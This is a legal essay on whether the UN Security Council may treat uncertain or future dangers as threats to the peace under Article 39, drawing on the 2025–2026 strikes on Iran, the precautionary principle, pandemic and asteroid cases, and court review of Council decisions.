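Governments could have endorsed these ideas at the World Summit in September 2005. But even the *Draft Outcome Document* that the General Assembly's president, Ping (2005), proposed in July did not adopt the five tests. It called force "an instrument of last resort" and only recognised "the need to continue discussing principles for the use of force".

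The final text that leaders approved, which appears in the UN General Assembly's *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*, omits both passages and mentions neither latent threats nor preventive force. Leaders reaffirmed that the Charter is "sufficient to address the full range of threats to international peace and security" and that the Council may order coercive action. Their phrase "threats to international peace and security" is closer to the Charter's wording than Ping's more general "security threats".

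In *International Law Aspects of the 2005 World Summit Outcome Document*, Kirgis (2005) reads this to mean that the Charter needs no amendment to deal with dangers its drafters had not considered, such as terrorism. He thinks leaders may also have meant to rule out coercion except in self-defence or with Council authorisation, but finds the text unclear.

The Summit therefore gives only weak support to the view that the Council may act on latent threats. A government that holds this view can argue that the "full range" includes latent threats, while its opponents can reply that a danger must first become a threat to peace. But two prominent UN reports had stated shortly before the Summit that no imminence requirement applied to the Council, and leaders did not write one into the text.

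### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear and military sites and killing commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. American intelligence agencies had concluded earlier that year that Iran could produce weapon-usable uranium within days, but that it was at least a year from having a missile warhead and had not decided to build a weapon.

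Israeli officials described the timing differently. According to *Are Israel’s actions in Iran illegal?*, the army called the operation "preemptive", while Ambassador Danny Danon told the Council it was a "preventative strike". In a letter of 17 June, quoted in Just Security's *Indefensible*, Israel told the Council that it faced an "existential and imminent threat" and had used "the last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons.

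Israel's "last window" argument changes the test of imminence from how soon the other side will attack, as in the *Caroline* formula, to how soon a state will lose the chance to prevent an attack. The argument has some force with nuclear weapons, because a state that waits until its enemy has a working bomb may be unable to act safely.

But a window of opportunity can open or close for reasons that have little to do with the enemy's plans. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, who defend the operation in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, say its timing seems to have depended partly on damage to Iran's air defences, the weakness of its ally Hezbollah and the end of a 60-day American deadline for talks. These facts explain why June was a good time for Israel to attack, but they do not show that an Iranian attack was imminent.

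The United States relied even less on timing. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) invoked the collective self-defence of Israel and described the danger from a "potential nuclear device", without using the word "imminent". It argued that it would be "catastrophically dangerous to assume" that Iran would not use a bomb.

In *Legal debate on the conflict between Israel and Iran*, Orakhelashvili identifies two main defences of Israel: that it was acting in anticipatory self-defence, and that it was already at war with Iran. The first defence requires an imminent attack, but Milanovic found no evidence of one and called Israel's action "almost certainly illegal". *Indefensible* makes the same argument and adds that Iran had strong reasons not to start a nuclear war, since Israel has dozens of nuclear weapons and could have destroyed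 Iran in return.

Cohen and Shany prefer the second defence. They accept that force against a distant future threat would probably be unlawful. But in their view Iran and its allied armed groups had been fighting Israel since October 2023, so Israel did not have to justify each new attack separately under Article 51. Its response only had to be necessary and proportionate, and it could act earlier against an expected escalation than a state at peace could.

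*Indefensible* answers that an armed conflict brings into effect the laws of war, which protect people on both sides, but does not give either side a right to attack. If it did, Iran could lawfully have bombed Israel on 12 June. This is the better argument. Some Iranian-backed groups were still firing at Israel, but Israel's strikes on nuclear plants did little to stop them.

On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States began a new campaign against Iran. In its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the US Mission to the United Nations said that any analysis of imminence had to take account of "decades" of Iranian conduct, and called the campaign the latest stage of an ongoing conflict. A violent record is evidence of what a government may be willing to do, and in 1977 the Council relied on South Africa's record. But a record going back to 1979 cannot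 show that an attack is close in 2026, because it would support the same claim in any year since.

Middle East Eye quotes Milanovic as saying that no Iranian attack was imminent "even on the broadest possible understanding of imminence". Hours before the campaign began, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating between the United States and Iran, said Iran had agreed never to hold material for a bomb. Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, concludes in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the American letter gives no legal basis for the attack.

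### What the Council did

The Council held emergency meetings on 13 and 22 June 2025. Several members called the Israeli attack illegal, and Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that the American one was lawful. Other members called for restraint and a return to talks. The Council neither authorised the strikes nor condemned them. In 1981, it unanimously condemned the bombing of Iraq's reactor twelve days after the attack, but this time a permanent member had taken part and could veto any resolution criticising the strikes.

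In 2026 the attackers again had no Council authorisation, as the TRT World Research Centre's *The War on Iran and the Unravelling of Legal Order* notes. In July, Iran asked the Council to condemn an American missile strike on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *Iran urges UN Security Council to condemn US attack on Darkhovin nuclear* (2026) from PressTV, an Iranian state outlet.

The Council's silence in June 2025 is weak evidence of what the law is, given the American veto. The lawyers' debate is more useful for Article 39, because even strong critics of the strikes did not think the world had to ignore Iran until an attack was near. *Indefensible* treats non-imminent threats to the peace as a matter for the Council. On 12 June, the day before Israel attacked, the IAEA had likewise found that Iran's lack of cooperation raised questions within the Council's competence.

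Cohen and Shany reply that the Council was unlikely to intervene. They had reason to doubt it would, since Russia and China had long resisted pressure on Iran, although Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions three months later. If the Council also had to wait until a danger was imminent, governments worried about a distant danger would have even less reason to go to it, and more reason to stretch the meaning of "imminent" and act alone.

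### What remains of concreteness

Dropping imminence does not mean that the Council can act on any fear. The arguments for a strict test still support three requirements.

First, the Council should name the source of the danger. The source need not be a state, as resolution 1540 shows. But unless the Council specifies the weapon, programme or activity it means, governments cannot tell what to stop doing or when the sanctions should end. For example, the Council should name "Iran's enrichment of uranium" rather than "the Iranian regime".

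Second, a finding of a threat must rest on evidence of present facts, and Poland lacked such evidence in 1946. Harsher measures should require stronger evidence. The Panel likewise wanted credible evidence of capability and "specific intent" before preventive military action.

Third, the Council should be able to explain how those facts could lead to the harm. In Iran's case in 2025, the steps ran from its stock of highly enriched uranium to a warhead, a missile and a decision to use them. Setting out the steps lets other members challenge each one and shows where a limited measure, such as an enrichment ban, could prevent the next. The lack of a decision to build a bomb was the main weakness in the argument for a determination, but it was a much stronger objection to bombing Iran.

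Time still matters for the choice of measures. If the remaining steps would take years, the Council can usually start with inspections or a narrow embargo and see whether they work. Sanctions may be too slow if the remaining steps would take days.

These requirements set no minimum likelihood for the harm, and a path can be easy to describe but very improbable. They also exclude some dangers that may be real. If scientists fear that a new technology could cause a catastrophe but cannot explain how, the Council would have a source and perhaps some evidence, but no path. Under the concrete-danger reading, the Council could investigate or make recommendations but could not impose sanctions until someone had worked out how the harm would happen.

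## What would a precautionary reading of Article 39 allow?

The precautionary reading would let the Security Council act against grave and irreversible harm before anyone has established how likely it is. The idea comes from environmental law, where governments often have to decide whether to restrict a chemical before scientists agree on its effects. A weak version would mainly help the Council justify modest, reversible measures when the evidence is incomplete, while a strong version would let it impose sanctions on a government for failing to prove that its programme was safe.

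### The weak and strong versions

In 1992, governments at a UN conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted a declaration on the environment and development. Under Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

This is the weak version of the precautionary principle, which rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay but does not require any particular step. A government that suspects a pesticide is killing bees can restrict it before laboratories have proved the link, or decide that a restriction would cost farmers too much.

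The strong version, as Stern and Wiener (2006) describe it in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, shifts the burden of proof to whoever creates the risk. The manufacturer would have to show that the pesticide was not unduly risky. This matters most when nobody knows how risky the pesticide is, because it stays on sale if the government has to prove harm but comes off the market if the manufacturer has to prove safety.

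The legal status of the precautionary principle is uncertain. Some governments call it only an "approach" because that word carries less legal weight, according to IISD's *The Precautionary Principle*. In a 1998 ruling on hormones in meat, the World Trade Organization's appeals body found it "less than clear" that states had widely accepted the principle as general or customary law (quoted in Townley 2018, *The Rise of Risk in International Law*). Townley sees precaution mainly as a tool for making decisions, rather than a rule that obliges or authorises a state to act. If that is right, the principle cannot add to the Security Council's powers under the Charter, and a government can only argue that the Council should use its existing powers in a precautionary way.

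### Precaution in security policy

Stern and Wiener argue that the United States adopted the precautionary principle against terrorism in September 2002. In that month's national security strategy, the government promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". President George W. Bush said the same year, "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long." Margot Wallström, the EU's environment commissioner, made a similar argument that year, saying that people who smell smoke do not wait until the house is burning down.

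Few politicians applied the precautionary principle consistently. Bush cited incomplete science as a reason for not joining the Kyoto agreement on climate change, while the German foreign minister, a Green, wanted new findings and a threat assessment before any war. Stern and Wiener conclude that governments should compare the consequences of each measure instead of favoring or opposing precaution in general.

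Stern and Wiener measure precaution by how early a government acts and how drastic its action is. By that standard, the invasion of Iraq was extremely precautionary. American and British officials also relied on the strong version of the precautionary principle when they said that Iraq had to prove it had no weapons. Olivier Godard, whom Stern and Wiener cite, objects that the war does not fit more careful versions of the principle. The European Commission's 2000 version, for example, requires scientific risk analysis, proportionate and provisional measures, and a comparison of costs and benefits. Stern and Wiener reply that the war matched the more aggressive versions, which leave these steps out. A careful version for the Council would have to include the steps Godard lists.

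The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more basic objection in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. If a government must avoid every course that nobody has proved safe, it can neither act nor refrain from acting, because both carry risks. Banning a pesticide, for example, may lead to poor harvests. The strong version seems to provide clear guidance only when people overlook all but one of the risks.

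In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) examines a related argument by Martin Peterson that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and so cannot serve as a rule for choosing between actions. The weak version largely avoids both objections because it does not tell a government which action to choose, so a government using it needs some other way to compare its options.

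### Applying the principle to Article 39

None of these sources applies the precautionary principle to Article 39, so any precautionary reading of the article is a reconstruction. Principle 15 gives such a reading only limited support, because the principle assumes that "threats" exist and concerns what to do about them while the science is incomplete. It therefore bears more directly on the Council's choice of measures than on whether a threat exists.

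The precautionary principle could still affect the finding of a threat by lowering the standard of proof for the link between present facts and future harm. Suppose a state's laboratory is altering a virus. Some virologists fear the new strain could start an epidemic serious enough to destabilise the region, others think it could not spread between people, and nobody has done the experiments that would settle the question.

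| Reading | What the Council would have to show | What it could order under Chapter VII |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete-danger | How the altered virus could cause an epidemic | Nothing until it can show this |
| Weak precautionary | The work is under way, and there are serious scientific grounds for fearing an epidemic | Inspections and a temporary pause |
| Strong precautionary | The laboratory has not proved that the virus is safe | Sanctions until it does |

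The strong version of the precautionary reading is hard to reconcile with the Charter. The Council has to determine that a threat exists, and a laboratory's failure to prove that its work is safe does not show that one does. That failure is suspicious if the laboratory is hiding its records, but not if the proof would require experiments that nobody knows how to do.

The weak version fits the text better, because the Council would still have to name the source of the danger and establish present facts. It just would not have to explain every step from those facts to the harm. Critics can fairly object that almost any technology worries a few scientists. To meet this objection, the Council would need a test of what counts as serious grounds, such as an assessment by scientists whom the accusing governments had not chosen.

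The Council already uses precaution in its sanctions once it has found a threat. Townley traces this in the resolutions on North Korea. In 2013, the Council required states to block financial services that "could contribute" to the country's nuclear or missile programmes. In 2016, it banned the supply of any item, except food and medicine, that a state determined could directly contribute to the capabilities of North Korea's armed forces. Later that year, it reversed the default for some scientific cooperation, requiring states to suspend it unless they determined that it would not help the weapons programmes.

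The last of these rules is a small example of the strong version, since doubt counts against the cooperation. But the Council adopted all three rules years after it found, in 2006, that North Korea was a clear threat. The rules are good evidence that the Council may impose broad sanctions as a precaution, but not that it may find a threat as a precaution.

### Weighing likelihood, harm and cost

One way to compare options is to calculate how much harm a measure can be expected to prevent. On this approach, acting is worthwhile if:

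**likelihood of the harm × size of the harm × share of the risk removed > cost of acting**

Suppose a danger has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people, and a measure would halve that chance. The expected number of deaths avoided is 0.01 × 10,000,000 × 0.5 = 50,000. That figure is an average. In 99 cases out of 100, the disaster would not have happened even without the measure, and in half of the remaining cases the measure prevents 10 million deaths.

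Now suppose that the measure is a trade embargo, and that the resulting shortages would kill 5,000 people.

| Likelihood of the disaster | Expected deaths avoided | Worth an embargo that kills 5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 500 | No |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | Break-even |
| 1% | 50,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 500,000 | Yes |

The break-even likelihood is the harm the embargo would do, divided by the harm threatened times the share of the risk the embargo would remove: 5,000 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.5) = 0.1%. If the experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, the Council cannot decide whether to impose the embargo from this calculation alone. But the calculation does support a less harmful measure. If inspections also removed half the risk and did only as much harm as 100 deaths, they would be worthwhile even at 0.01%. The Council therefore does not have to settle how likely the danger is when a measure does little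 enough harm to be worthwhile at the lowest credible estimate.

The share of the risk that the embargo removes can be as uncertain as the likelihood. If the target government ignores the embargo, that share may be 5% instead of half. At a likelihood of 1%, the expected number of deaths avoided then falls from 50,000 to 5,000, and the embargo only breaks even.

John Yoo, who served in Bush's Justice Department, proposed a test of this kind for self-defence. Stern and Wiener report that Yoo would allow a preventive attack if the probability and size of an expected attack with weapons of mass destruction, together with the chance of stopping it, outweighed the disadvantages of acting. A state that used this test alone would choose all the numbers itself, so the objections to unilateral preventive war would still apply. In the Council, other governments could at least challenge the numbers before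 a vote.

The calculation helps with choosing measures, but it cannot show that a threat exists. It can justify acting against a very unlikely danger if the measure imposes very little burden. If the Council treated every favourable result as a threat to the peace, a danger could become a threat only because sanctions had become less burdensome, even though the danger itself had not changed.

### When the likelihood is a guess

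Townley distinguishes measurable risks from dangers that people know too little about to measure. Russian roulette is a measurable risk, since the chance of death is one in six. But when a foreign species enters a new ecosystem, scientists may not know how likely it is to do damage or what the damage would be. Most dangers that reach the Council are closer to the second kind, because they depend on secret decisions or on events that have never happened.

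Averaging the experts' guesses does not solve the problem. If three equally credible experts put the likelihood at 0.01%, 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 3.67%, which gives about 183,500 expected deaths avoided. The highest guess accounts for about 91% of that figure. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three guesses together and takes the cube root, is about 0.46% and gives about 23,000. The choice of average changes the answer about eightfold, and governments would probably choose the one that suited them.

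Waiting for better evidence also carries a risk, which depends on when the disaster could happen. If the 1% chance in the earlier example is spread evenly over ten years, a year's delay adds about 5,000 expected deaths, a tenth of the number the embargo would prevent if imposed now. The delay may still be justified if a year of research is likely to show whether the embargo is needed. But if most of the danger falls in the first few months, an embargo imposed after the research is finished may prevent little.

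Very small chances of enormous harm are harder still. Suppose something has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, and a measure would halve that chance. The measure would avoid 4,000 expected deaths, or only 4 if the chance is really one in a billion. Nobody can reliably tell these two chances apart for an event without precedent, and anyone who also counts people who might have been born later can justify almost any measure.

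Weighing the risks of action and inaction in the same way is a better safeguard than ignoring chances below some limit. Any limit is arbitrary, and a chance of disaster that is tiny over one year may not be tiny over a century. If a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts in favour of sanctions, then the chance that the sanctions will provoke a nuclear war has to count against them. The Council would often be unable to estimate either chance, which would give it a reason to investigate but not to impose drastic measures.

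### Harm caused by the precaution

A measure can create new dangers even if the danger it addresses is real. Stern and Wiener make this point about Iraq. Finding a weapon after the invasion would not by itself have shown that the war was worthwhile, because the war might have helped terrorists recruit, tied down troops needed elsewhere and led other governments to disbelieve the next warning. After the invasion, Iraqi authorities told the IAEA that thieves had taken 380 tons of high explosives that the agency had kept under seal.

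Certainty that a danger exists is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary to justify acting, since an uncertain danger can be large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of acting. The Cato Institute's *Terrible Ifs* similarly criticises American defence policy for spending heavily against worst cases while ignoring their probability, and for taking resources from more probable dangers.

Governments can also badly underestimate the expense and loss of life from acting. Stern and Wiener compare a 2003 forecast for the Iraq war, of about $125 billion in expenses and 35,000 deaths over thirty years, with a later study's count of $268 billion and 32,000 deaths in the first two to three years. An error of that size can reverse the result of the calculation as easily as misjudging the danger can.

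Their remedy is an expert body that reviews risks, costs and side effects before a government acts, much as a White House office already does for American health and environmental rules. They recommend a similar body to help the Security Council apply the last of the High-level Panel's five tests, which compares acting with doing nothing. They accept that such reviews cause delay, but say experts can study likely scenarios in advance and shorten the review when a decision is urgent.

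Such a body would be most useful for questions on which there are data, such as how many people an embargo would harm. It would be less useful for judging a government's secret intentions. The permanent members would also argue about who sat on it, because its published estimates would make vetoing a measure or exaggerating a danger more embarrassing.

### Ebola and COVID-19

The Council has several times had to decide how to describe an epidemic that was already killing people but whose effects on peace were uncertain. Because the disease existed in each case, the threat was uncertain but not a future one.

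By September 2014, Ebola had killed more than 2,600 people in West Africa, according to Akst's *Ebola Outbreak Threatens World Security*. On 18 September, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2177 (2014)*. In the preamble, the Council said that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries and, "unless contained", might lead to more civil unrest and social tension. It then determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security".

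The Council had identified harm already under way and a way the disease could lead to wider disorder, without estimating how likely that disorder was. This resembles the weak precautionary reading, but a supporter of the concrete-danger reading could also have voted for the determination, because the danger was specific, the facts were undisputed and it was fairly clear how the disease could lead to disorder.

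The measures were also mild. The Council imposed no sanctions and, as ASIL's *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* recounts, urged governments to follow the World Health Organization's temporary recommendations. ESIL Reflections credits the resolution mainly with coordinating international efforts and attracting money. Wilson's *Collective Security, ‘Threats to the Peace’, and the Ebola Outbreak* reads the resolution as finding a "threat to the peace", but the resolution does not mention Chapter VII. It is therefore weak evidence that the Council may use coercion against an uncertain harm.

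COVID-19 had killed more than half a million people when the Council adopted resolution 2532 on 1 July 2020, according to UN News' *Stalled Security Council resolution adopted, backing UN’s global humanitarian ceasefire call* (2020). The Council again referred to the "unprecedented extent" of the disease but found only that it was "likely to endanger" international peace and security. The number of deaths did not decide the wording, since COVID-19 received the weaker label despite having killed nearly 200 times as many people.

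The difference may have a legal explanation. Ebola was concentrated in a few fragile countries, where the Council feared that the epidemic could reverse years of peacebuilding. The effects of COVID-19 on peace were spread across the world and harder to trace. The Council took a similarly cautious view of HIV/AIDS in 2000, when it said that the epidemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". ESIL Reflections notes that when the Council dealt with Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, it identified the armed conflict as the threat, not the disease.

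But politics probably explains more of the difference. The Secretary-General called for a global ceasefire on 23 March 2020, and the Council took more than three months to support him. ESIL Reflections reports that the United States wanted the text to mention the "Wuhan virus" and objected to any reference to the World Health Organization, while China wanted no criticism of how it had handled the outbreak. The United States and Russia also worried that a ceasefire could hamper their military operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. In 2014, by contrast, the United States had worked with China to promote the Ebola resolution.

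ESIL Reflections also argues that the United States could not have vetoed a reference to the World Health Organization, because the veto does not apply to recommendations. This is wrong, since Article 27 exempts only procedural matters, and the Soviet Union vetoed recommendations on Spain in 1946. The American objection was therefore a real obstacle, and the weak wording is little evidence of how dangerous the members thought the pandemic was.

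Some governments doubt that future or uncertain dangers should be called threats to the peace. In a debate on climate change, South Africa complained that the Council often used Chapter VII for issues that might not threaten the peace, when other parts of the Charter would have been more appropriate.

### An asteroid with measured odds

Asteroids show how precaution works when the likelihood of a danger can be measured, because astronomers can calculate the chance that a known asteroid will hit the Earth. Two groups endorsed by the UN have divided the work since 2014. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) tracks dangerous objects and issues warnings, while the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of space agencies, considers how to deflect them. The groups have agreed when each kind of response should begin.

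| Response | Chance of impact | Size of the object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit set |
| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| Governments start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

Astronomers discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide. In late January 2025, IAWN issued a warning because the chance of an impact in December 2032 had reached 1.3%. NASA's estimate peaked at about 3.1% on 18 February, well below the 10% threshold for preparations on the ground, and fell to almost nothing within a week.

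The rise in February did not mean the danger was growing. At first, astronomers know only a wide band of places where the asteroid might pass. If the band is 100 times as wide as the Earth and the Earth lies inside it, the chance of a hit is roughly 1%. When better observations halve the width of the band and the Earth is still inside, the chance doubles. Usually the band narrows until the Earth is outside it, and the chance drops to zero. The Council would therefore have been wrong to treat each increase as proof of a worsening threat.

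The expected harm was also modest. *Las técnicas de defensa planetaria a la luz del derecho internacional* (Domínguez-Expósito, 2025) cites a 2006 NASA study of how often asteroids of different sizes strike and how many people they would kill. Dividing the deaths from a strike by the number of years between strikes gives the average deaths per year.

| Diameter | Estimated deaths | Average interval | Deaths per year, on average |
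|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 metres | 5,000 | 250–500 years | 10–20 |
| Over 140 metres | 50,000 | 5,000 years | 10 |
| Over 1 kilometre | Over 1 billion | 1 million years | Over 1,000 |
| Over 10 kilometres | 6 billion | 100 million years | 60 |

Assuming an impact would kill 5,000 people, the expected toll of asteroid 2024 YR4 was 65 deaths at a 1.3% chance of impact and 155 at 3.1%. The actual toll of an impact would have depended on where the asteroid fell, from no deaths in an empty stretch of ocean to very many in a large city. Early calculations included a possible impact site in India.

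The average is highest for objects over 1 kilometre, although such impacts are extremely rare. Here a tiny chance of vast harm deserves attention because the estimate is based on craters and orbits. The first useful response was to look for the objects. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026) report in *Enabling planetary defense* that most surveys have found none of that size on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Telescopes have therefore greatly reduced the expected harm at little cost, without the Security Council having to find a threat to the peace.

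### The Council's role in asteroid defence

An asteroid that might hit Earth fits the word "existence" in Article 39 better than a bomb that nobody has decided to build. The asteroid is already in orbit, so the threat exists now, even though astronomers are uncertain about its path.

The harder question is whether an asteroid threatens peace or only lives and property. Domínguez-Expósito argues that an impact could threaten both, by displacing whole populations and disrupting trade and food supplies. Kendal and colleagues describe a more direct way an asteroid could lead to conflict. The places it might hit form a corridor across several countries, and a partly successful deflection could move the danger from one country to another. Equipment for deflecting asteroids could also be used as a weapon against satellites.

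SMPAG (2021) summarised the conclusions of its group of lawyers and technical experts for the UN's committee on outer space. The group notes that under Chapter VII the Council has "extraordinary power" to deal with a threat to the peace. The Council could authorise or require states to do things that other treaties forbid, such as exploding a nuclear device in space, which the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits. The lawyers speak only for themselves and call several of their points tentative. The summary gives no probability at which an asteroid would become a threat to the peace.

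Without the Council's authorisation, a state that wanted to use a nuclear device against an asteroid would need another legal excuse. The lawyers consider necessity, which excuses an otherwise illegal act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The impact threat would have to be "clearly and objectively established", so a 1% chance of impact eight years ahead would almost certainly not be enough. Yet Domínguez-Expósito points out that deflecting an asteroid takes years or even decades, and that a nuclear device may be the only option if governments start too late. As with self-defence, the strict rule for a state acting alone is a reason to let the Council act earlier.

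Domínguez-Expósito proposes that the Council declare a threat to the peace as soon as astronomers detect an object that is highly likely to hit the Earth. Domínguez-Expósito uses the word "risk", and not yet "threat", for an impact that would not clearly affect peace, for example because the object was small or would fall in the open sea. The Council could still treat such a risk as a threat if Chapter VI proved inadequate.

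The proposal for a likely impact is reasonable, but the argument about lesser risks is weak, because needing Chapter VII powers does not show that the conditions for using them are met. Domínguez-Expósito also cites the legal scholar David Koplow, who treats the Ebola resolution as a precedent for using Chapter VII against a natural danger. That precedent is limited because the Council took no enforcement measures. Another writer, Poole, doubts that the Council would find a threat to the peace, since it has largely avoided treating natural disasters as such threats.

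Kendal and colleagues write that, with 2024 YR4, the public saw "the activation of a plan to make a plan". IAWN and SMPAG could share information and recommend a mission, but no state had a clear mandate to launch one. The Council might not have provided that mandate, because a permanent member outside the corridor could have vetoed a mission that put its own territory at risk. SMPAG's lawyers suggest that the General Assembly could then recommend a mission, although this could not override the ban on nuclear explosions. Stipsits (2023), in *Legal Considerations on a Regional Security Organization for Planetary Defence*, considers a regional organisation, citing the Council's "cumbersome" decision-making.

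Kendal and colleagues suggest that the Council could approve a single exception to the nuclear ban if a case met criteria agreed in advance. Governments would find it easier to agree on such criteria before an asteroid appeared, when none of them knew whose territory it might hit.

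## Who can overrule the Council if it acts on a forecast?

No court has a general power to annul a determination under Article 39. Judges can examine one only when they must do so to decide another question, and no international court has yet struck one down. If the Council finds a threat that never materialises, the remedy is usually political. A permanent member can veto a proposed finding, but it can also veto a later decision to end the effects of one, keeping them in place for years.

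### Namibia and Lockerbie

At the San Francisco conference, governments rejected proposals to let the International Court of Justice review the Council's decisions. In the Namibia case, the Court accordingly said that it had no powers of judicial review or appeal over other UN bodies. It still considered the objections to the resolutions, a practice lawyers call incidental review, because it could not explain the resolutions' legal consequences without deciding whether they were valid.

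The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* upheld the resolutions and said the Council's responsibility extends to situations that "might lead to a breach of the peace". This helps a Council that wants to act early, but the judges were discussing Article 24, not the test in Article 39. The facts were also unusually clear, in a way that a forecast cannot be. When South Africa offered more evidence about the aims of apartheid, the Court replied that it needed none because the laws were a matter of public record.

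The Lockerbie case came closer to challenging a Council determination. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans in November 1991, and Britain and the United States demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya relied on the 1971 Montreal Convention, under which a state that does not extradite a suspect must send the case to its own prosecutors. In March 1992, Libya asked the International Court of Justice to forbid Britain and the United States to coerce it. The Court's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992) records Britain's objection that Libya wanted to "fetter the Security Council".

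The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later the Council imposed an arms embargo and a ban on flights to and from Libya. *Resolution 748 (1992)* identified the threat as Libya's failure "to demonstrate by concrete actions its renunciation of terrorism" and to meet the Council's earlier requests. The bombing had happened more than three years earlier, so the finding was partly a forecast that Libya might support further attacks. The Council also told states to apply the measures regardless of their earlier treaties and contracts.

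On 14 April the International Court of Justice refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5. It reasoned that Article 25 obliged both sides to carry out resolution 748, and that under Article 103 this duty prevailed over the Montreal Convention. Franck, an American scholar of international law, thinks the majority "rather softly" assumed that it could review the Council's action and found nothing wrong with it. That is possible, but a court ruling on an urgent request can respect a binding order without deciding whether it could ever overturn one. Judge Weeramantry, who dissented, still thought that the Council "and no other" judges whether a threat exists. Libya, Britain and the United States ended the case by agreement in 2003, so the Court never had to decide whether it could overrule the Council.

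### Two tribunals that had to judge their own creator

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to create the court that was trying him. The trial judges at the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, refused to consider the argument. The appeals judges overruled them in 1995, because any court must be able to decide whether it has authority to hear a case. They wrote that the Council's discretion is very wide but not unlimited, and that the Charter does not treat the Council as "unbound by law". They said that courts have less room to review the Council's decisions when its discretion is wider, but keep some power to do so when a decision manifestly contradicts the UN's purposes and principles.

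The judges did not explore those limits further. War had broken out in Yugoslavia long before the Council acted, and Tadić no longer disputed that there was a threat. The decision therefore gives little guidance on dangers that have not yet led to violence.

Tadić had argued that the tribunal was unlawful because it had not brought peace, and the judges answered that a measure's legality does not depend on whether it later succeeds. By the same reasoning, if the Council has good grounds in March to fear an attack, its finding of a threat does not become unlawful because no attack has come by December. But that would not justify keeping the measures once those grounds had gone.

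The Lebanon tribunal took a narrower view of its own powers. A bomb killed the former Lebanese prime minister Rafic Hariri in Beirut in February 2005. Lebanon and the UN negotiated an agreement to create the tribunal, but Lebanon never ratified it. In resolution 1757 (2007), the Council found that the attack "and its implications" threatened international peace and security, and it put the agreement's provisions into force under Chapter VII. The vote was ten to none, with five abstentions. Defence lawyers argued that the attack had caused serious political trouble inside Lebanon but no international threat.

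In July 2012 the trial judges ruled that they had no authority to review the resolution, according to JURIST's *Lebanon tribunal confirms jurisdiction over accused Hariri assassins* (2012). The appeals judges agreed in October by four to one. In the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Decision on the Defence Appeals* (2012), the majority declined to follow *Tadić*. It held that review could not be merely incidental if a ruling against the resolution would close the tribunal. It also saw no standard to apply, because the Charter sets no criteria for a threat and the Council need not give specific reasons. The majority said that any attempt to check the finding from outside would be "mere speculation".

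The point about closing the tribunal is weak. A court that finds it has no jurisdiction always ends the case, and a court that may only find itself lawful is not really examining the question. The lack of a standard is a much more serious problem, especially for a finding about the future.

European courts have reviewed Council measures indirectly. In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice said that it could not review a Council resolution, but it reviewed the EU regulation that carried one out and annulled it as it applied to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen without letting him answer the evidence. The resolution still bound EU governments. Companies that lose money because the Council acted on a mistaken forecast might win a similar case, but the Council's determination of a threat would remain in force.

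| Case | Could the judges examine the Council's decision? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Namibia* (1971) | Yes, while answering another question | Resolutions valid |
| *Lockerbie* (1992) | Left open | Libya's request refused |
| *Tadić* (1995) | Yes, to establish the tribunal's own authority | Tribunal lawful |
| *Kadi* (2008) | No, only the EU law carrying it out | EU law annulled for Kadi |
| Lebanon tribunal (2012) | No, with one dissent | Appeals dismissed |

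### What could a court check in a forecast?

David Baragwanath, the dissenting judge on the Lebanon tribunal, proposed a limited test for reviewing the Council's decisions. He took it from a 1977 English case about a minister who could act when "satisfied" that a local authority was behaving unreasonably. The judges in that case could not replace the minister's judgement with their own, but they could ask whether the facts that judgement depended on existed, whether the minister had taken them into account and whether irrelevant facts had influenced the decision. Baragwanath also considered whether the Council had acted for an improper purpose.

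Baragwanath thought Resolution 1757 passed the test. More attacks had followed Hariri's killing, so in his view the Council could reasonably find in 2007 that the threat was "still smouldering". That danger lay partly in the future, which suggests that a court could also apply the test to a forecast.

Suppose the Council finds that a new chemical plant threatens the peace because it could produce nerve gas within two years.

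| Question | Could a court answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the plant exist, and is there evidence of what it can make? | Yes, if the judges can see the evidence |
| Did the Council find a threat and give a reason? | Yes, from the resolution and the debate |
| Did members really want to ruin a competitor's exports? | Only in a blatant case |
| Is the chance of an attack 2% or 20%? | No |

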